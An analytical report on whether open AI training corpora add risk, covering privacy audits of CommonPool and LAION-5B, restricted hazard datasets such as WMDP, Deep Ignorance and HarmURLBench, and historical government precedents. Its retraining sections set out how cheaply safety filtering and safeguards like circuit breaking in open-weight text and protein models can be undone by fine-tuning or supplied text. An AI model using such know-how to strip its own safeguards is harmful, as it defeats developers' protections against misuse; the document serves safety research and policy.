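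Hong and colleagues reject the defense that this material was already on the public web, because people publish information for a particular purpose and audience. A job seeker who posts a résumé for employers hasn't agreed to every other use of it. The person concerned may not have posted the material, or may no longer control it. One US social security number first appeared on a social media account but reached CommonPool through a different website, so deleting the original would not have kept it out of the dataset. By April 2025, 21.4% of the links in their sample had stopped working, sometimes because the site now refused access, but the captions were still in the dataset.

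Their central idea is "practical obscurity", a term from legal scholarship for the protection people get when information about them is accessible but scattered, hard to find or short-lived. The aggregation claim applies to personal data because collecting it in one place destroys that protection, so a person can lose privacy even though every item was already public.

CommonPool arguably preserves much of the obscurity of the personal documents in it. The matched résumés made up about one sample in 76,000, so nobody would find a neighbour's by browsing. That protection disappears when someone runs detection software over the whole collection, though the auditors, who ran it on a subset, had to discard many false matches by hand.

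The argument applies only partly to hazardous knowledge. Hong and colleagues hold that exposure can wrong a person even if no criminal ever uses the information, and no other number can substitute for that person's passport number. A technical method does harm only if somebody carries it out, and the same method often appears in many places. So "it was already public" is an inadequate defence for either kind of dataset, but for technical text someone still has to show that the collection makes a harmful task easier.

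### The argument that openness leads to repair

LAION maintains that open datasets are the safest because anyone can inspect them and help fix them. Much of the record supports this. Outsiders got thousands of leaked keys cancelled. Thiel could check LAION's data only because it was public, and Stanford's work led to a cleaner dataset and to reports that could help remove the images from the web.

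Secret datasets probably have similar problems. Birhane and colleagues thought it almost certain that large technology companies' filters had the same failings. Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023) treats LAION-5B as an extreme example of a wider failure by AI developers to keep or share clear records of their training data. Outsiders can find faults only in data they can see, so counting scandals makes open datasets look worse than closed ones. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that audits like theirs might push developers towards more secrecy.

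But the repairs came late, and Hong and colleagues' audit describes no corrected version of CommonPool, although users had downloaded the DataComp datasets 2.2 million times. LAION-5B stayed online for more than a year after its release. By March 2023, LAION had calculated fingerprints of its images to stop people from tampering with the dataset, and it later used those fingerprints to find the illegal links. If it had obtained the child-protection organisations' lists by that March, it could have run the check about nine months before Stanford's report. Thiel, quoted in PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024), said that nobody should have open-sourced such a dataset "without a lot more rigorous attention". Hong and colleagues likewise argue that testing the cleaning methods beforehand reduces risk more than auditing the result later.

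The repairs also didn't reach existing copies. Fortune (2023) reported that Stanford wanted everyone who had built a dataset from LAION-5B to delete or clean it, and websites to stop offering an older version of Stable Diffusion. Birhane and colleagues cite three image datasets that people kept sharing, and researchers kept using in hundreds of papers, after their creators had retracted them. They concluded that retraction was the wrong answer and that a restrictive research licence would be better.

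That suggestion weakens the claim that a closed dataset would have prevented these audits. Thiel needed access to LAION-5B, but the public didn't need it at the same time. A curator could give a dataset to vetted auditors first and publish it after they finish. But Thiel and Truffle Security were outsiders who chose their own targets, and a curator who picks the auditors may pick people less likely to cause trouble.

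How much a later repair helps also depends on what someone has found. Once a company cancels a leaked key, every copy becomes useless, including those in old crawls that Common Crawl can't edit. When a website deletes an illegal image, people who haven't already downloaded it can no longer get it through the link. Nobody can cancel a laboratory method, so it stays just as useful to everyone with an old copy of the corpus.

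For hazardous knowledge, checks before publication therefore matter more than audits afterwards, but they are also harder. Truffle Security could look for fixed formats, and LAION could compare its data with lists of known images. A curator looking for dangerous technical documents has no such format to scan for, and a list of known examples would itself be a guide to the material.

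## Collections of public documents that researchers restricted

Safety researchers sometimes have to build such lists because their experiments need examples of hazardous text. Three projects selected documents that were already public and then restricted access to the selection. This looks like expert support for the aggregation claim, since restricting a selection of public papers would serve little purpose if selecting them added nothing. The strength of that support depends on the researchers' reasons and on what else they published.

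### The WMDP biology papers

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, wrote 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security to measure how much hazardous knowledge a model has. They also tested unlearning, altering a trained model so that it loses its knowledge of one subject but keeps the rest. For this they collected a forget set of text on the subject the model should lose and a retain set of harmless text on related subjects.

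Both biology sets consist of papers from PubMed, a public index of biomedical research. The forget set has about 24,500 papers, including those used to write the biology questions. Li and colleagues released the retain set, about 60,000 papers on general biology, without restriction. Anyone who wants the forget set has to fill in a form from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that took part in the project, listing their affiliations and collaborators and agreeing not to share the papers without permission. Applicants should normally receive the papers within 24 hours, which leaves little time to check who they are.

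Neither the form nor the paper gives a reason for the restriction. Li and colleagues come closest when they explain how they chose their questions. They thought a dataset of truly sensitive information would help attackers, so they asked about neighbouring or preliminary knowledge instead. Experts then removed 122 biology questions that they still considered too sensitive. The restricted papers may have seemed riskier than the remaining questions because a question tests a single fact, while the paper behind it may describe a whole method.

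SecureBio's form doesn't cover the computer-security forget set, which has only about 1,000 passages, according to the Center for AI Safety's *WMDP Benchmark* page. Li and colleagues collected the passages from the code-sharing site GitHub and published their full method: the search terms, the instructions for the language model that rated each passage, and the minimum rating. Anyone could use it to build a similar collection. For the biology papers, they give the source and purpose but no list.

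The experts Li and colleagues consulted worried most about biology and chemistry. The researchers also point out that security knowledge is often as useful to defenders as to attackers. But someone can often use attack code as it stands, while a biology paper leaves all the laboratory work to do. If the researchers had restricted documents according to how much each one helps its reader, the security passages might have needed the stricter treatment. The biology restriction makes more sense as a response to the worst possible outcome, because that part of the project mainly covers agents that could cause a pandemic.

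### What Deep Ignorance published and withheld

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used the restricted papers to build a hazard filter. They had a language model extract key terms from the papers and removed any training document that contained two or more of them. In a weaker version, they ran a classifier on some of the flagged documents and kept the ones it labeled harmless. They then trained models with and without the filter to test whether filtering kept the models from learning the subject.

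O'Brien, Casper and colleagues released their code and models, but wrote that "in an abundance of caution, we avoid releasing our dataset of filtered pretraining data". They kept this sentence in the conference version of the paper (2026).

"Filtered pretraining data" could mean the documents that passed the filter or the ones it removed. The difference hardly matters, because EleutherAI, the non-profit that led the project, has published the unfiltered data. Anyone who had either part could remove it from the published data to get the other. This table is based on EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* collection on Hugging Face and the paper. Annealing is a final stage of training on more specialised text.

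| Material | Published? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining data before filtering (410 million documents) | Yes |
| Annealing data before filtering (89 million documents) | Yes |
| Models trained on filtered and unfiltered data | Yes |
| Filtering and testing code | Yes |
| Data after filtering | No |
| List of removed documents | No |

Every document that the filter removed is still public in those two downloads. O'Brien and colleagues withheld only the information about which documents it removed.

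Knowing which pretraining documents the filter removed would be of little use. The filter removed about 34.5 million of the 410 million documents, and most of those it removed were presumably harmless. Someone searching only the removed documents would have about a twelfth as many to look through. Ai2 already publishes selections this narrow, since the average folder in Dolma 3 Pool holds 20 million pages on one topic.

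The classifier's scores could be more revealing. O'Brien and colleagues used them to pick the 80,000 highest-scoring documents from the annealing data, fewer than one in a thousand. A list of those documents would come much closer to Bostrom's attention hazard. But models learned less about the subject from them than from the same amount of text from the WMDP papers, so the experts' selection was better than the classifier's.

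Withholding the list doesn't prevent others from making a similar one. The filtering took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 processors, or 2,880 processor-hours, which would cost about $5,800 at $2 per processor-hour. An outsider would also need a set of example papers from which to derive the key terms, and access to the original set requires filling out SecureBio's form.

In a blog post, also titled *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI describes the knowledge it filtered for as "not unsafe in itself", because it only stands in for more dangerous knowledge, and says this allowed the team to be fairly open about its data. But the filter removed 34.5 million documents based on a few words, so it may also have caught some that are more dangerous than the WMDP papers, and nobody could have read them all to check. That would be a sensible reason for caution, though O'Brien and colleagues don't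 give it.

### Public pages that answer harmful requests

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, studied whether AI agents become more willing to help with harmful requests after reading web pages on the subject. They took 320 requests from HarmBench, an existing safety test, and looked for real web pages related to each one.

A language model wrote a search query, and a search tool sent it to Google, DuckDuckGo and Yandex. GPT-4 then rated up to 15 results on a scale from 1 (the page opposes the request) to 5 (the page provides everything the request asks for). The first model used the ratings to improve its query, for up to ten rounds. The finished list, HarmURLBench, has 1,405 pages, with at most one per request at each rating.

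The researchers found a page with the highest rating for 296 of the 320 requests (92.5%). This is good evidence that the information was already public, because the pages came from ordinary search engines, with no more than 150 results per request.

The 296 pages don't all contain dangerous instructions, because some of the requests are for copyrighted text, and a page that reproduces the text in full also gets a 5. GPT-4 judged how completely a page answered the request, and nobody tested whether the instructions would work. Two graduate students in language processing checked the ratings on a sample of 300 pages. They could tell whether a page looked like a full answer, but a specialist might have noticed missing or wrong steps that they didn't. The queries were designed to find enabling pages, so the results don't show how common such pages are on the web.

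Nawal and colleagues restricted access to the list of web addresses even though every page on it was public. According to the *HarmURLBench* dataset page, they review each application by hand. Users must identify themselves, use the data only for safety research, and promise not to share the addresses or saved pages. But the paper describes the search method in full, including its query templates, so someone else could repeat the search.

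The list would save its user a few hours at most. Reading 150 results at a minute each takes two and a half hours, and many requests probably needed fewer. The restricted files record the round in which each page turned up. If Nawal and colleagues published the average round for the top-rated pages, readers would learn how hard such pages are to find without seeing any addresses. The dispute over corpora badly needs this kind of direct measurement of search effort.

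The list supports the aggregation claim in a different way, because it covers many requests at once. Someone who wanted to train a model to comply with harmful requests, or to compare many possible attacks, would get the results of up to 3,200 searches in one download. The saved copies would also remain after the original pages were gone. Someone with a single aim would gain much less from the list.

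### Checking a filter without publishing a reading list

Restricting a research dataset inconveniences a few other researchers. Restricting an open corpus is harder because its curators want outsiders to be able to check their work. O'Brien and colleagues (2026) name several leading developers that mention filtering harmful content out of their pretraining data, and find that none explains precisely what it removed, how much, or how it judged the result. An open project could prove its filtering claims by publishing the data, but this can also expose the documents it meant to remove.

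| What the project publishes | What outsiders can check | What they learn about the removed documents |
|---|---|---|
| Raw and filtered data | Both dangerous documents that remain and harmless ones that are gone | The complete list |
| Filtered data only | Dangerous documents that remain | Nothing directly |
| Raw data only | What the filter started with | Nothing |
| Neither | Nothing | Nothing |

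Publishing only the filtered data does little to protect the list of hazardous documents when the raw data came from a public source. If a project starts with Common Crawl and documents every step, someone can repeat all the steps except the hazard filter and compare the results to find what it removed. The project could make this harder by keeping some of the other steps secret, so that the hazardous documents are hard to tell apart from billions of pages discarded as spam or poor writing. But then nobody could reproduce the corpus, and reproducibility is one of the main reasons for publishing it.

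Publishing both the filtered and unfiltered versions of a corpus becomes riskier as filters improve. Deep Ignorance removed 34.5 million documents, and EleutherAI expects better filters to remove far less data. That would be good for the models, but a shorter list of removed documents would be more useful to an attacker.

One compromise is to publish summary statistics, such as the share of documents removed from each source and the filter's error rate on a labelled test set. Li and colleagues did something like this with the 122 questions they kept private, reporting only a model's overall accuracy on them before and after unlearning. Both scores were close to those on the public questions, which suggests that the public questions are a reasonable substitute. In its announcement *The WMDP Benchmark*, the Center for AI Safety uses this result to support the public test. Readers still have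 to trust the researchers' figures and choice of questions, and statistics can't reveal kinds of dangerous documents that the researchers never thought of.

A trusted outside auditor could provide a more independent check. The project would give the auditor the removed documents and the filtered corpus, and the auditor would publish its findings but not the documents. The auditor would again need full-text search, because a random sample alone would be too weak. If the auditor read 30,000 randomly chosen documents from the roughly 375 million in the filtered Deep Ignorance pretraining data and found nothing dangerous, they could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 37,500 dangerous documents remained.

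The auditor would also have to be independent of the project. The UK AI Security Institute has relevant expertise, but several of its staff co-wrote *Deep Ignorance*, so it would be a poor choice to check that paper's filter. Child-protection organisations played a similar role for LAION, though they had lists of known images to work from.

A project might also show the auditor an edited version of its removal list. To rule this out, it could publish a digital fingerprint of the complete list when it releases the corpus, and the auditor could later confirm that the list they were shown matches. It should not publish a separate fingerprint for each document, because anyone with the raw data could compute the same fingerprints and identify every removed document.

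Outsiders can also test a filter by its effect on models, without seeing any documents. According to the model page for EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the team trained its models with identical settings except for the filtering. On one version of the WMDP biology questions, the unfiltered model scored 36.3% and the most strictly filtered one scored 24.4%, about what guessing would give. Anyone can download both models and repeat the test. The result is strong evidence that the filter removed most of what the questions cover, but it can't show that no dangerous document remains. This method also requires a second training run, which would be very expensive for a large model.

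A project that wants an open corpus would probably do best to publish the filtered data and have an independent auditor examine the removed documents. Anyone could then look for documents the filter missed, while only a few people would see the ones it caught. Someone might still reconstruct the removal list from public sources, so the project should use a broad filter if it can do without the extra text.

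### Whether the restrictions are evidence of risk

None of the three teams reports testing whether its collection would help anyone cause harm. Their decisions reflect judgement, and a careful researcher may restrict a dataset even when the risk is very small. The reasoning can be written as a rule:

withhold if (chance of harm × size of harm) > cost of withholding

Suppose, with invented numbers, that misuse would do $1 billion of damage. If withholding a dataset costs other researchers $1,000 in inconvenience, it is worth withholding whenever the chance of misuse is above one in a million. If withholding a whole training corpus would cost $10 million in lost research, the chance would have to exceed one in a hundred. Two teams that agree about the risk could therefore make opposite decisions. The access forms show that the researchers thought the risk was above a very low threshold, but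 they don't show how far above it.

The researchers may also have had other reasons for restricting these documents. The saved pages in HarmURLBench still belong to their publishers, which would explain the research-only terms and the address for removal requests even if the pages were harmless. Researchers also try to keep test questions out of training data. Ecosyste.ms' *The WMDP Benchmark*, a copy of the project's public instructions, shows a password next to a download of the multiple-choice questions. A published password can't keep people out, but it may stop crawlers from collecting the questions. An access form could serve a similar purpose.

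These three cases are also a biased sample, because researchers chose to restrict something in each one. By contrast, Essential AI published its detailed subject labels, and Li and colleagues published the method for building their computer-security set.

The data that researchers left open may be better evidence than the data they restricted. EleutherAI published the raw Deep Ignorance data, a huge mixed collection, after its own filter had flagged tens of millions of documents in it. Most of that text was already available in other corpora, so republishing it added little, but EleutherAI still didn't publish a sorted version of the collection. SecureBio made a similar distinction between 60,000 general papers and 24,500 selected ones. If these experts are right, the risk comes mainly from expert selection, and a corpus without hazard labels adds much less.

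The selection may also be more valuable for training a model than for reading, because a model can learn from all 24,500 papers and nobody is going to read that many. O'Brien and colleagues (2026) suggest that getting good data may become the main obstacle to teaching a filtered model what it is missing. They note that the WMDP project cost more than $200,000, and estimate that collecting a good training set could cost tens of thousands of dollars and take a lot of expert help. They acknowledge that nobody knows how closely the effort put into such a dataset is related to how well it works.

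## Retraining filtered models on public data

A corpus can add to risk even if nobody reads it, because a model can learn from it. If a developer removes hazardous text from its training data and then publishes the model's weights, anyone who downloads them can train the model further (fine-tune it) on text they choose, and may be able to teach it what the developer left out. They can also paste a document into the prompt for the model to use. A published corpus could supply the text in both cases. The added risk depends on how hard it is to undo the filtering and on what other text the person could have used.

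### What filtering removes

Deep Ignorance, the project that withheld its filtered data, is probably the most thorough published test of a hazard filter on text models. O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from DCLM, a public web corpus, and the last 50 billion from an annealing mix with more scientific text.

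The filter used key terms to flag 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of the annealing documents, and the strict version removed all of them. In the milder version, a classifier cleared almost half of the flagged annealing documents, so only 4.96% of the annealing mix was removed. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing used for training, so a developer can't easily cite the computing required as a reason to skip this step.

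Measuring the effect was harder. O'Brien and colleagues found that a model could score 46% on the WMDP biology questions by always picking the longest of the four answers. They had stopped training once the unfiltered model reached 50%, only four points higher. So they made two harder versions of the test. One leaves out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The other never shows the options together, and checks which answer the model assigns the highest probability.

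The strictly filtered model did no better than guessing when the models couldn't see the answer options. Filtering also lowered the score on the multiple-choice version, but slightly less than the best safeguards that developers add after training. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge and common sense.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, got a much smaller effect at Anthropic. They removed documents that a classifier rated as harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and compared models trained with and without the filter. Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They call this a 33% reduction because guessing alone gives 25%, and they count only what the model scored above that:

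(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 2.9 ÷ 8.7 = 33%

By the same measure, the strict Deep Ignorance filter removed all of the model's advantage over guessing on the version of the test without answer options. The comparison is loose because the models, questions and teams' priorities differed. Chen and colleagues chose a cut-off that left the model's other abilities intact, while O'Brien and colleagues preferred removing too much to removing too little.

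The most accurate classifier Anthropic tested on documents written by a language model was a large model following written instructions. But when Chen and colleagues combined it with a smaller classifier in a two-step filter, the filter did not work, and the model trained on the filtered data scored slightly higher than one trained without filtering. They suspect that real training documents differ too much from the synthetic ones. A curator who checks a hazard filter only against labelled examples could therefore be badly wrong about what a model will learn from the remaining text.

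Filters that remove whole documents also miss a lot. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu. When they removed medical documents, the largest model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with one-thirtieth of the compute. When they instead removed medical words and phrases, it did only as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the compute. Models evidently learn a good deal from stray passages in documents on other subjects, so a corpus may still teach part of a subject after curators remove every document about it.

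### How well the filter held

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach their filtered models the missing subject. They made two training passes through the restricted WMDP papers, a total of 305 million tokens and about 10,000 steps (a step is one adjustment of the model's weights). They describe the filtered models as resistant for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times what the safeguards that developers add after training could withstand.

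The likely reason is that those safeguards hide knowledge the model still has. Circuit breaking, for example, scrambles a model's internal activity when a forbidden subject comes up. It quickly stopped working even when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on Wikipedia articles unrelated to biological threats. The filtered models' scores didn't change after the same training, presumably because they had no hidden knowledge to uncover.

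Filtering seems to withstand retraining this well only when it removes knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues also tested another group's models, trained on data filtered for toxic and other harmful content, and found that they weren't consistently harder to corrupt than unfiltered models. They suspect that precise facts come from a small number of documents, which a filter can remove, whereas a model needs no particular facts to be abusive or to comply with a harmful request. If they are right, the toxicity filters used in most open corpora would withstand retraining less well than filters that remove hazardous knowledge.

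Filtered models' resistance to retraining is impressive mainly in comparison with the alternatives. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 300 million tokens is not much, and that anyone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning could run thousands more at little extra cost. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one such retraining run would cost about $50 in rented computing for someone who already had suitable text and knew how to train a model.

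Reversing this kind of filtering may take less skill than it used to. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes how someone without expertise in biology, helped by an AI coding agent, reversed a similar filter in a genome model over a weekend.

Suitable text is probably the most expensive part of retraining a filtered model. If a set like the WMDP papers would cost tens of thousands of dollars, as O'Brien and colleagues suggest it might, the text costs hundreds of times as much as the computing. A published corpus could make retraining easier if it made suitable text cheaper to select.

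### Supplying the text in the prompt

Retraining isn't always necessary. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of 1,000 WMDP papers. The questions were meant to be hard for a non-expert but trivial for anyone with the abstract. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model prevented this, but none of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with supplied text.

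This reading comprehension test shows that a filtered model can find a fact in a paragraph, which is much easier than guiding someone through a laboratory method or noticing what a paper leaves out.

O'Brien and colleagues also point out that if a search tool can fetch the right document for a model, a person can use the same tool directly, so the model adds little. This argument is fair for facts but less convincing for explanation, since participants in the uplift trials often misread material they already had. A model that had never studied a subject might still explain a paper on it in simpler terms.

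A filtered open-weight model could also search a downloaded corpus on someone's own machine. It would depend more on what it found there than an unfiltered model would, because it had never learned the subject.

The same weakness can be useful to a company that keeps its model's weights private. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that such a company could filter the model's training data, then give the model access to a library of sensitive documents only for trusted users. The developer of an open-weight model cannot control what people put in the prompt.

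### Restoring protein models

Maiwald and colleagues ran their own experiments on protein language models. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. During training, researchers hide some of the letters and the model learns to fill them in. Scientists can then use the model to predict, for example, how a mutation will affect a protein. Developers usually release these models with open weights, and some have left viral data out of the training set as a safeguard.

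The team, from the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford, SecureBio and other institutions, trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on about 50 million public sequences. The broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, which made up 4.8% of the sequences. The narrowest removed only proteins from viruses that infect humans, which made up 0.1%.

The filtered models did worse than the unfiltered ones on viral proteins and about as well on other proteins. The gap on viral proteins grew with model size. From the smallest model to the largest, filtered models improved 36% as much as unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of viral mutations, with a plausible range from 13% to 60%. For other proteins, the figure was 99%.

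Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral sequences they had left out, which restored almost all of the lost performance. The table shows the cost of restoring the ability to fill in hidden amino acids, the most expensive ability to restore. The paper gives the cost for the largest model, and the other costs are calculated from its computing figures at the same rate of $4 an hour for one H100 processor.

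| Model size (parameters) | Cost of computing |
|---|---|
| 35 million | under $0.15 |
| 150 million | $1 to $1.50 |
| 650 million | $14 to $15 |
| 3 billion | $47 to $79 |

Restoring the largest model's ability to predict the effects of mutations was cheaper, at about $16 to $24. The restored models were slightly worse on non-viral proteins than before.

Maiwald and colleagues suggest that cost could become a substantial obstacle to restoring much larger models. If the trend in the table continued, a model ten times the size of the largest might cost a few hundred or a few thousand dollars. That would be far more than $79, but most organised groups could still afford it. The projection is rough because the team trained each model only once and checked the largest one at only four points during retraining.

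The researchers measured how well the models predict properties of viral proteins. Nobody has worked out how such scores relate to a person's ability to cause harm. The researchers nevertheless acknowledged that their conclusion could be an information hazard in Bostrom's sense. They published the results but not the models, the filtered or removed data, or the fine-tuning code, although every sequence came from a public source.

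### Why text and protein models may differ

O'Brien and colleagues call filtering tamper-resistant and Maiwald and colleagues say it is not durable, yet attacking either filter costs less than $100 in computing. The largest protein model needed roughly 0.8 to 1.3 billion tokens of retraining, more than O'Brien and colleagues used on their models, though the counts aren't strictly comparable because a protein token is a single amino acid. The conclusions differ mainly because O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with other safeguards, which are even easier to undo, while Maiwald and colleagues compared it with what an attacker could afford.

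The two studies differ more in how easily someone can get the data. Public databases record which organism each protein comes from. Maiwald and colleagues used these records to decide which sequences to remove, and the same records can be used to find the sequences to put back. They left the cost of finding data out of their estimate because most of the data is public, but warned that this may not be reasonable for other kinds of data. Papers and web pages have no comparable record of whether they would help teach a model about biological threats, so O'Brien and colleagues had to rely on a collection that experts had chosen.

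Biological sequences may also be easier to infer from one another, since related species share ancestors. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) reports that genome models can sometimes recover excluded knowledge quickly, for instance by generalising between species in the same genus. Maiwald and colleagues found less of this in proteins. When they removed only some families of viruses, performance fell mostly on those families, so the models could not infer them from the others. Shared ancestry is therefore only a partial explanation.

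The choice of test may matter as much as the type of data. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also used medicine as a stand-in. They removed the documents with the most medical content from FineWeb-Edu, trained a text model of about a billion parameters on the rest, and fine-tuned it on medical papers. After 100,000 tokens of fine-tuning, it predicted the wording of such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. That is about ten papers of the average length in Dolma 3's PDF collection, and about 1/3,000 of the text that the Deep Ignorance models received.

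Ten papers are too few to teach medicine, so the model probably learned mostly how medical papers are written. That is enough to predict their wording better but not to answer many factual questions. The protein study raises a similar doubt, because its most expensive result also concerns filling in missing pieces. However, the protein model also regained its ability to predict mutations, which has a practical use for scientists.

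Glarou and Jaggi tried to make filtering harder to undo. At regular intervals during training, they used some of the removed documents to push the model away from medical text. This raised the retraining needed about 20-fold, to 2.09 million tokens, which is still only a couple of hundred papers.

### What a published corpus adds

The two medical experiments show how convenient published corpora are for retraining filtered models. Rathi and Radford, and separately Glarou and Jaggi, trained their models on FineWeb-Edu and then restored the missing medical knowledge with the PubMed section of the Common Pile. An attacker could do the same. But medicine is so broad that almost any set of medical papers would work, and the papers in the Common Pile were already openly available.

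A corpus provides far more text than retraining requires, and the difficulty is choosing the right documents. Dolma 3's training mix has about 19,000 times as many tokens as O'Brien and colleagues used to retrain each model.

A curated corpus also has little advantage over raw Common Crawl here for someone who already knows which documents they want. Extracting and cleaning trillions of tokens is a big job, but they would need only a few thousand documents, which are quick to clean.

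Subject labels could save more money than cleaning does. In an invented example, choosing and checking the text for a retraining run costs $20,000, cleaning it costs $200 and computing costs $100. A clean but unlabelled corpus would save at most $200, while labels that cut the cost of choosing and checking by a quarter would save $5,000. Existing labels probably save less for a hazardous subject, because they separate chemistry from history much more reliably than they separate a dangerous method from ordinary chemistry.

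A text corpus adds almost nothing for biological models, because the sequences are already in public databases with the necessary labels. The curators of Dolma or FineWeb can't change that. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering may need to be combined with controls on access to the models or the data. Controlling the data could work only for sequences that aren't already widely available.

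The strongest reason to think corpora add little is that people can use a different model. O'Brien and colleagues say their models are weaker than other open-weight models of similar size, and EleutherAI also published the unfiltered version. Someone who wanted the missing knowledge would gain nothing by retraining a filtered model, because they could download a better one that already has it.

That could change if the best open-weight models were all filtered. Unfiltered models would still be available, because developers can't recall them, but they would be getting old. The benefit of retraining a new filtered model would depend on how much better it was than the best unfiltered one. If the filtered model scored 65 on some measure of general ability and the unfiltered one scored 60, the benefit would be small. If the newest filtered model later scored 90, an attacker would have a much better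 reason to retrain it, and well-chosen text would be more useful than it is today.

Fully open projects would then have a problem that other developers don't, because publishing the unfiltered corpus alongside a filtered model gives everyone the missing documents, already in a format that suits the model. EleutherAI did this with Deep Ignorance at little risk, because the models were weak and much of the text was already public. A project with a much stronger model would have less reason to rely on its filter, especially if its corpus included rare documents or labels that made the hazardous ones easy to select.

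## Government and scientific rules on collections of public information

Before open training corpora existed, governments had to decide whether to publish potentially dangerous collections of their own records. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, US agencies took maps, aerial images and other geographic data off their websites in case terrorists used them to choose or study targets. The agencies had to act quickly and with little guidance. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the US Geological Survey then asked RAND how much such data would help an attacker and how officials should decide what to restrict.

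### RAND's two questions

Baker, Lachman and colleagues (2004), in *America's Publicly Available Geospatial Information*, describe three steps for deciding whether to restrict a dataset. An official first asks whether it would help someone choose a target or plan an attack, and then whether the same information is easy to get elsewhere. If the dataset would help an attacker and is hard to replace, the official weighs the security gained by restricting it against what other users would lose. The marginal-risk framework for AI models leaves out that last comparison.

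For the full study, *Mapping the Risks*, one group of RAND analysts worked through imagined attacks on American sites and listed what the attackers would need to know. Another group searched more than 5,000 federal websites and found 465 programmes and offices, at 30 agencies and departments, that published geographic data. From these they picked 629 datasets that looked most likely to contain sensitive information. Together, the two groups rated each dataset's usefulness and looked for substitutes, such as another dataset, a trade journal or a view of the site from the road.

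| RAND's judgement | Datasets | Share of the 629 |
|---|---|---|
| Looked relevant at first glance | 493 | 78.4% |
| Potentially useful to an attacker | 36 | 5.7% |
| Potentially useful and hard to get elsewhere | 4 | 0.6% |
| Essential to an attack | 0 | 0% |

The first row gives the opinion of RAND's geographic data experts before they talked to the experts on attacks. The fall from 78% to 6% suggests that people who know a dataset well but don't know what an attacker needs greatly overestimate its danger.

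RAND found no public information that was essential to attackers, partly because attackers are flexible. If they can't find the plans of one building, they can choose another building or a method that doesn't need plans. They could usually find a target's location from many sources, but details of its layout and current security were much scarcer. RAND advised officials to examine such data most closely.

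Agencies had already withdrawn 39 of the datasets that RAND identified, including all four that it rated both useful and hard to replace. RAND rated the other 35 as low or lower, so about nine in ten of these withdrawals probably did little for security. It thought they may have been prudent right after the attacks but wanted the agencies to reconsider them. Its analysts could still assess the withdrawn datasets because they found old copies in web archives, or at least detailed descriptions.

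The ratings are the judgements of one team, and nobody tested them. RAND also chose the datasets because they looked sensitive, so the share of all federal data that would help an attacker is probably even smaller. More importantly for the dispute over corpora, the study excluded sensitive information that someone might create by combining several sources, although RAND accepted that an attacker might do this. The counts are therefore good evidence that most individual datasets were harmless, but they don't test the aggregation claim.

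### The same questions asked of a corpus

An analyst would have to ask RAND's questions about individual documents, because a corpus of billions of pages will always contain something useful to an attacker. A laboratory paper in Dolma 3 might help an attacker, but it is easy to find elsewhere if the journal still hosts it. A deleted forum post that supplied a missing detail might be both useful and hard to find elsewhere, at least for someone who doesn't search web archives. The same might be true of a leaked password that still works after its owner has removed it from the page.

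RAND's staff could discuss 629 datasets one by one, but reading the 9.7 billion pages in Dolma 3's pool at a minute each would take one person about 81,000 working years of 2,000 hours. Judging usefulness takes an expert, so a curator could make the job manageable by checking for substitutes first where software can do so. A program can test whether a page's address still loads and whether the same text appears in other collections.

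Suppose a hazard filter flags 8% of the pool, close to the rate in the Deep Ignorance data, and a quarter of the flagged pages are no longer on the live web, in line with Pew's figure. That makes 194 million flagged pages that are no longer live. If one in 100 of those has no close substitute (an invented figure), the experts have about 1.9 million pages to read. At a minute each, that would take a team of 16 about a year. A large project could afford such a team, though a minute isn't long to judge a technical document.

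The check for substitutes is the weak point, because a program that looks for matching text would count two pages as irreplaceable even if they describe the same method in different words. People could often replace published information about a power station by going to look at it, and the nearest equivalent for a technical document is probably asking an AI model.

### Reading rooms instead of a database

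In 1999 the US Congress had to deal with a collection of chemical accident scenarios that worried security officials mainly because it would put them all in one place. The Clean Air Act required plants that held large amounts of extremely hazardous chemicals to send the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) a risk management plan by 21 June that year. Each plan estimated how far the harm from an accident could spread beyond the site, including in the worst case. The plans were supposed to be public, partly so that neighbours would know the risks and discuss them with the company. But EPA would also have a national electronic database of these scenarios, and officials feared what would happen if it spread online.

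Congress responded with the *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (1999), which became law on 5 August. According to an EPA fact sheet, the Act restricted public access to the scenarios for a year while the government assessed the risk and wrote permanent rules. The Act also barred officials from releasing national or statewide rankings of named plants based on the scenarios.

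In 2000 EPA and the Department of Justice issued the final rule, which let anyone who showed identification read paper copies of the scenarios in federal reading rooms. Visitors could see the scenarios for up to ten plants anywhere in the country each month, and could take notes but not make copies.

Under these rules, a person could find out in one visit what an accident at the local plant might do, but finding out which plant in the country would endanger the most people required comparing thousands of scenarios. At ten plants a month, one person would need more than eight years to get through even 1,000. Twenty people working together could do it in five months, but each would have to show identification, probably several times.

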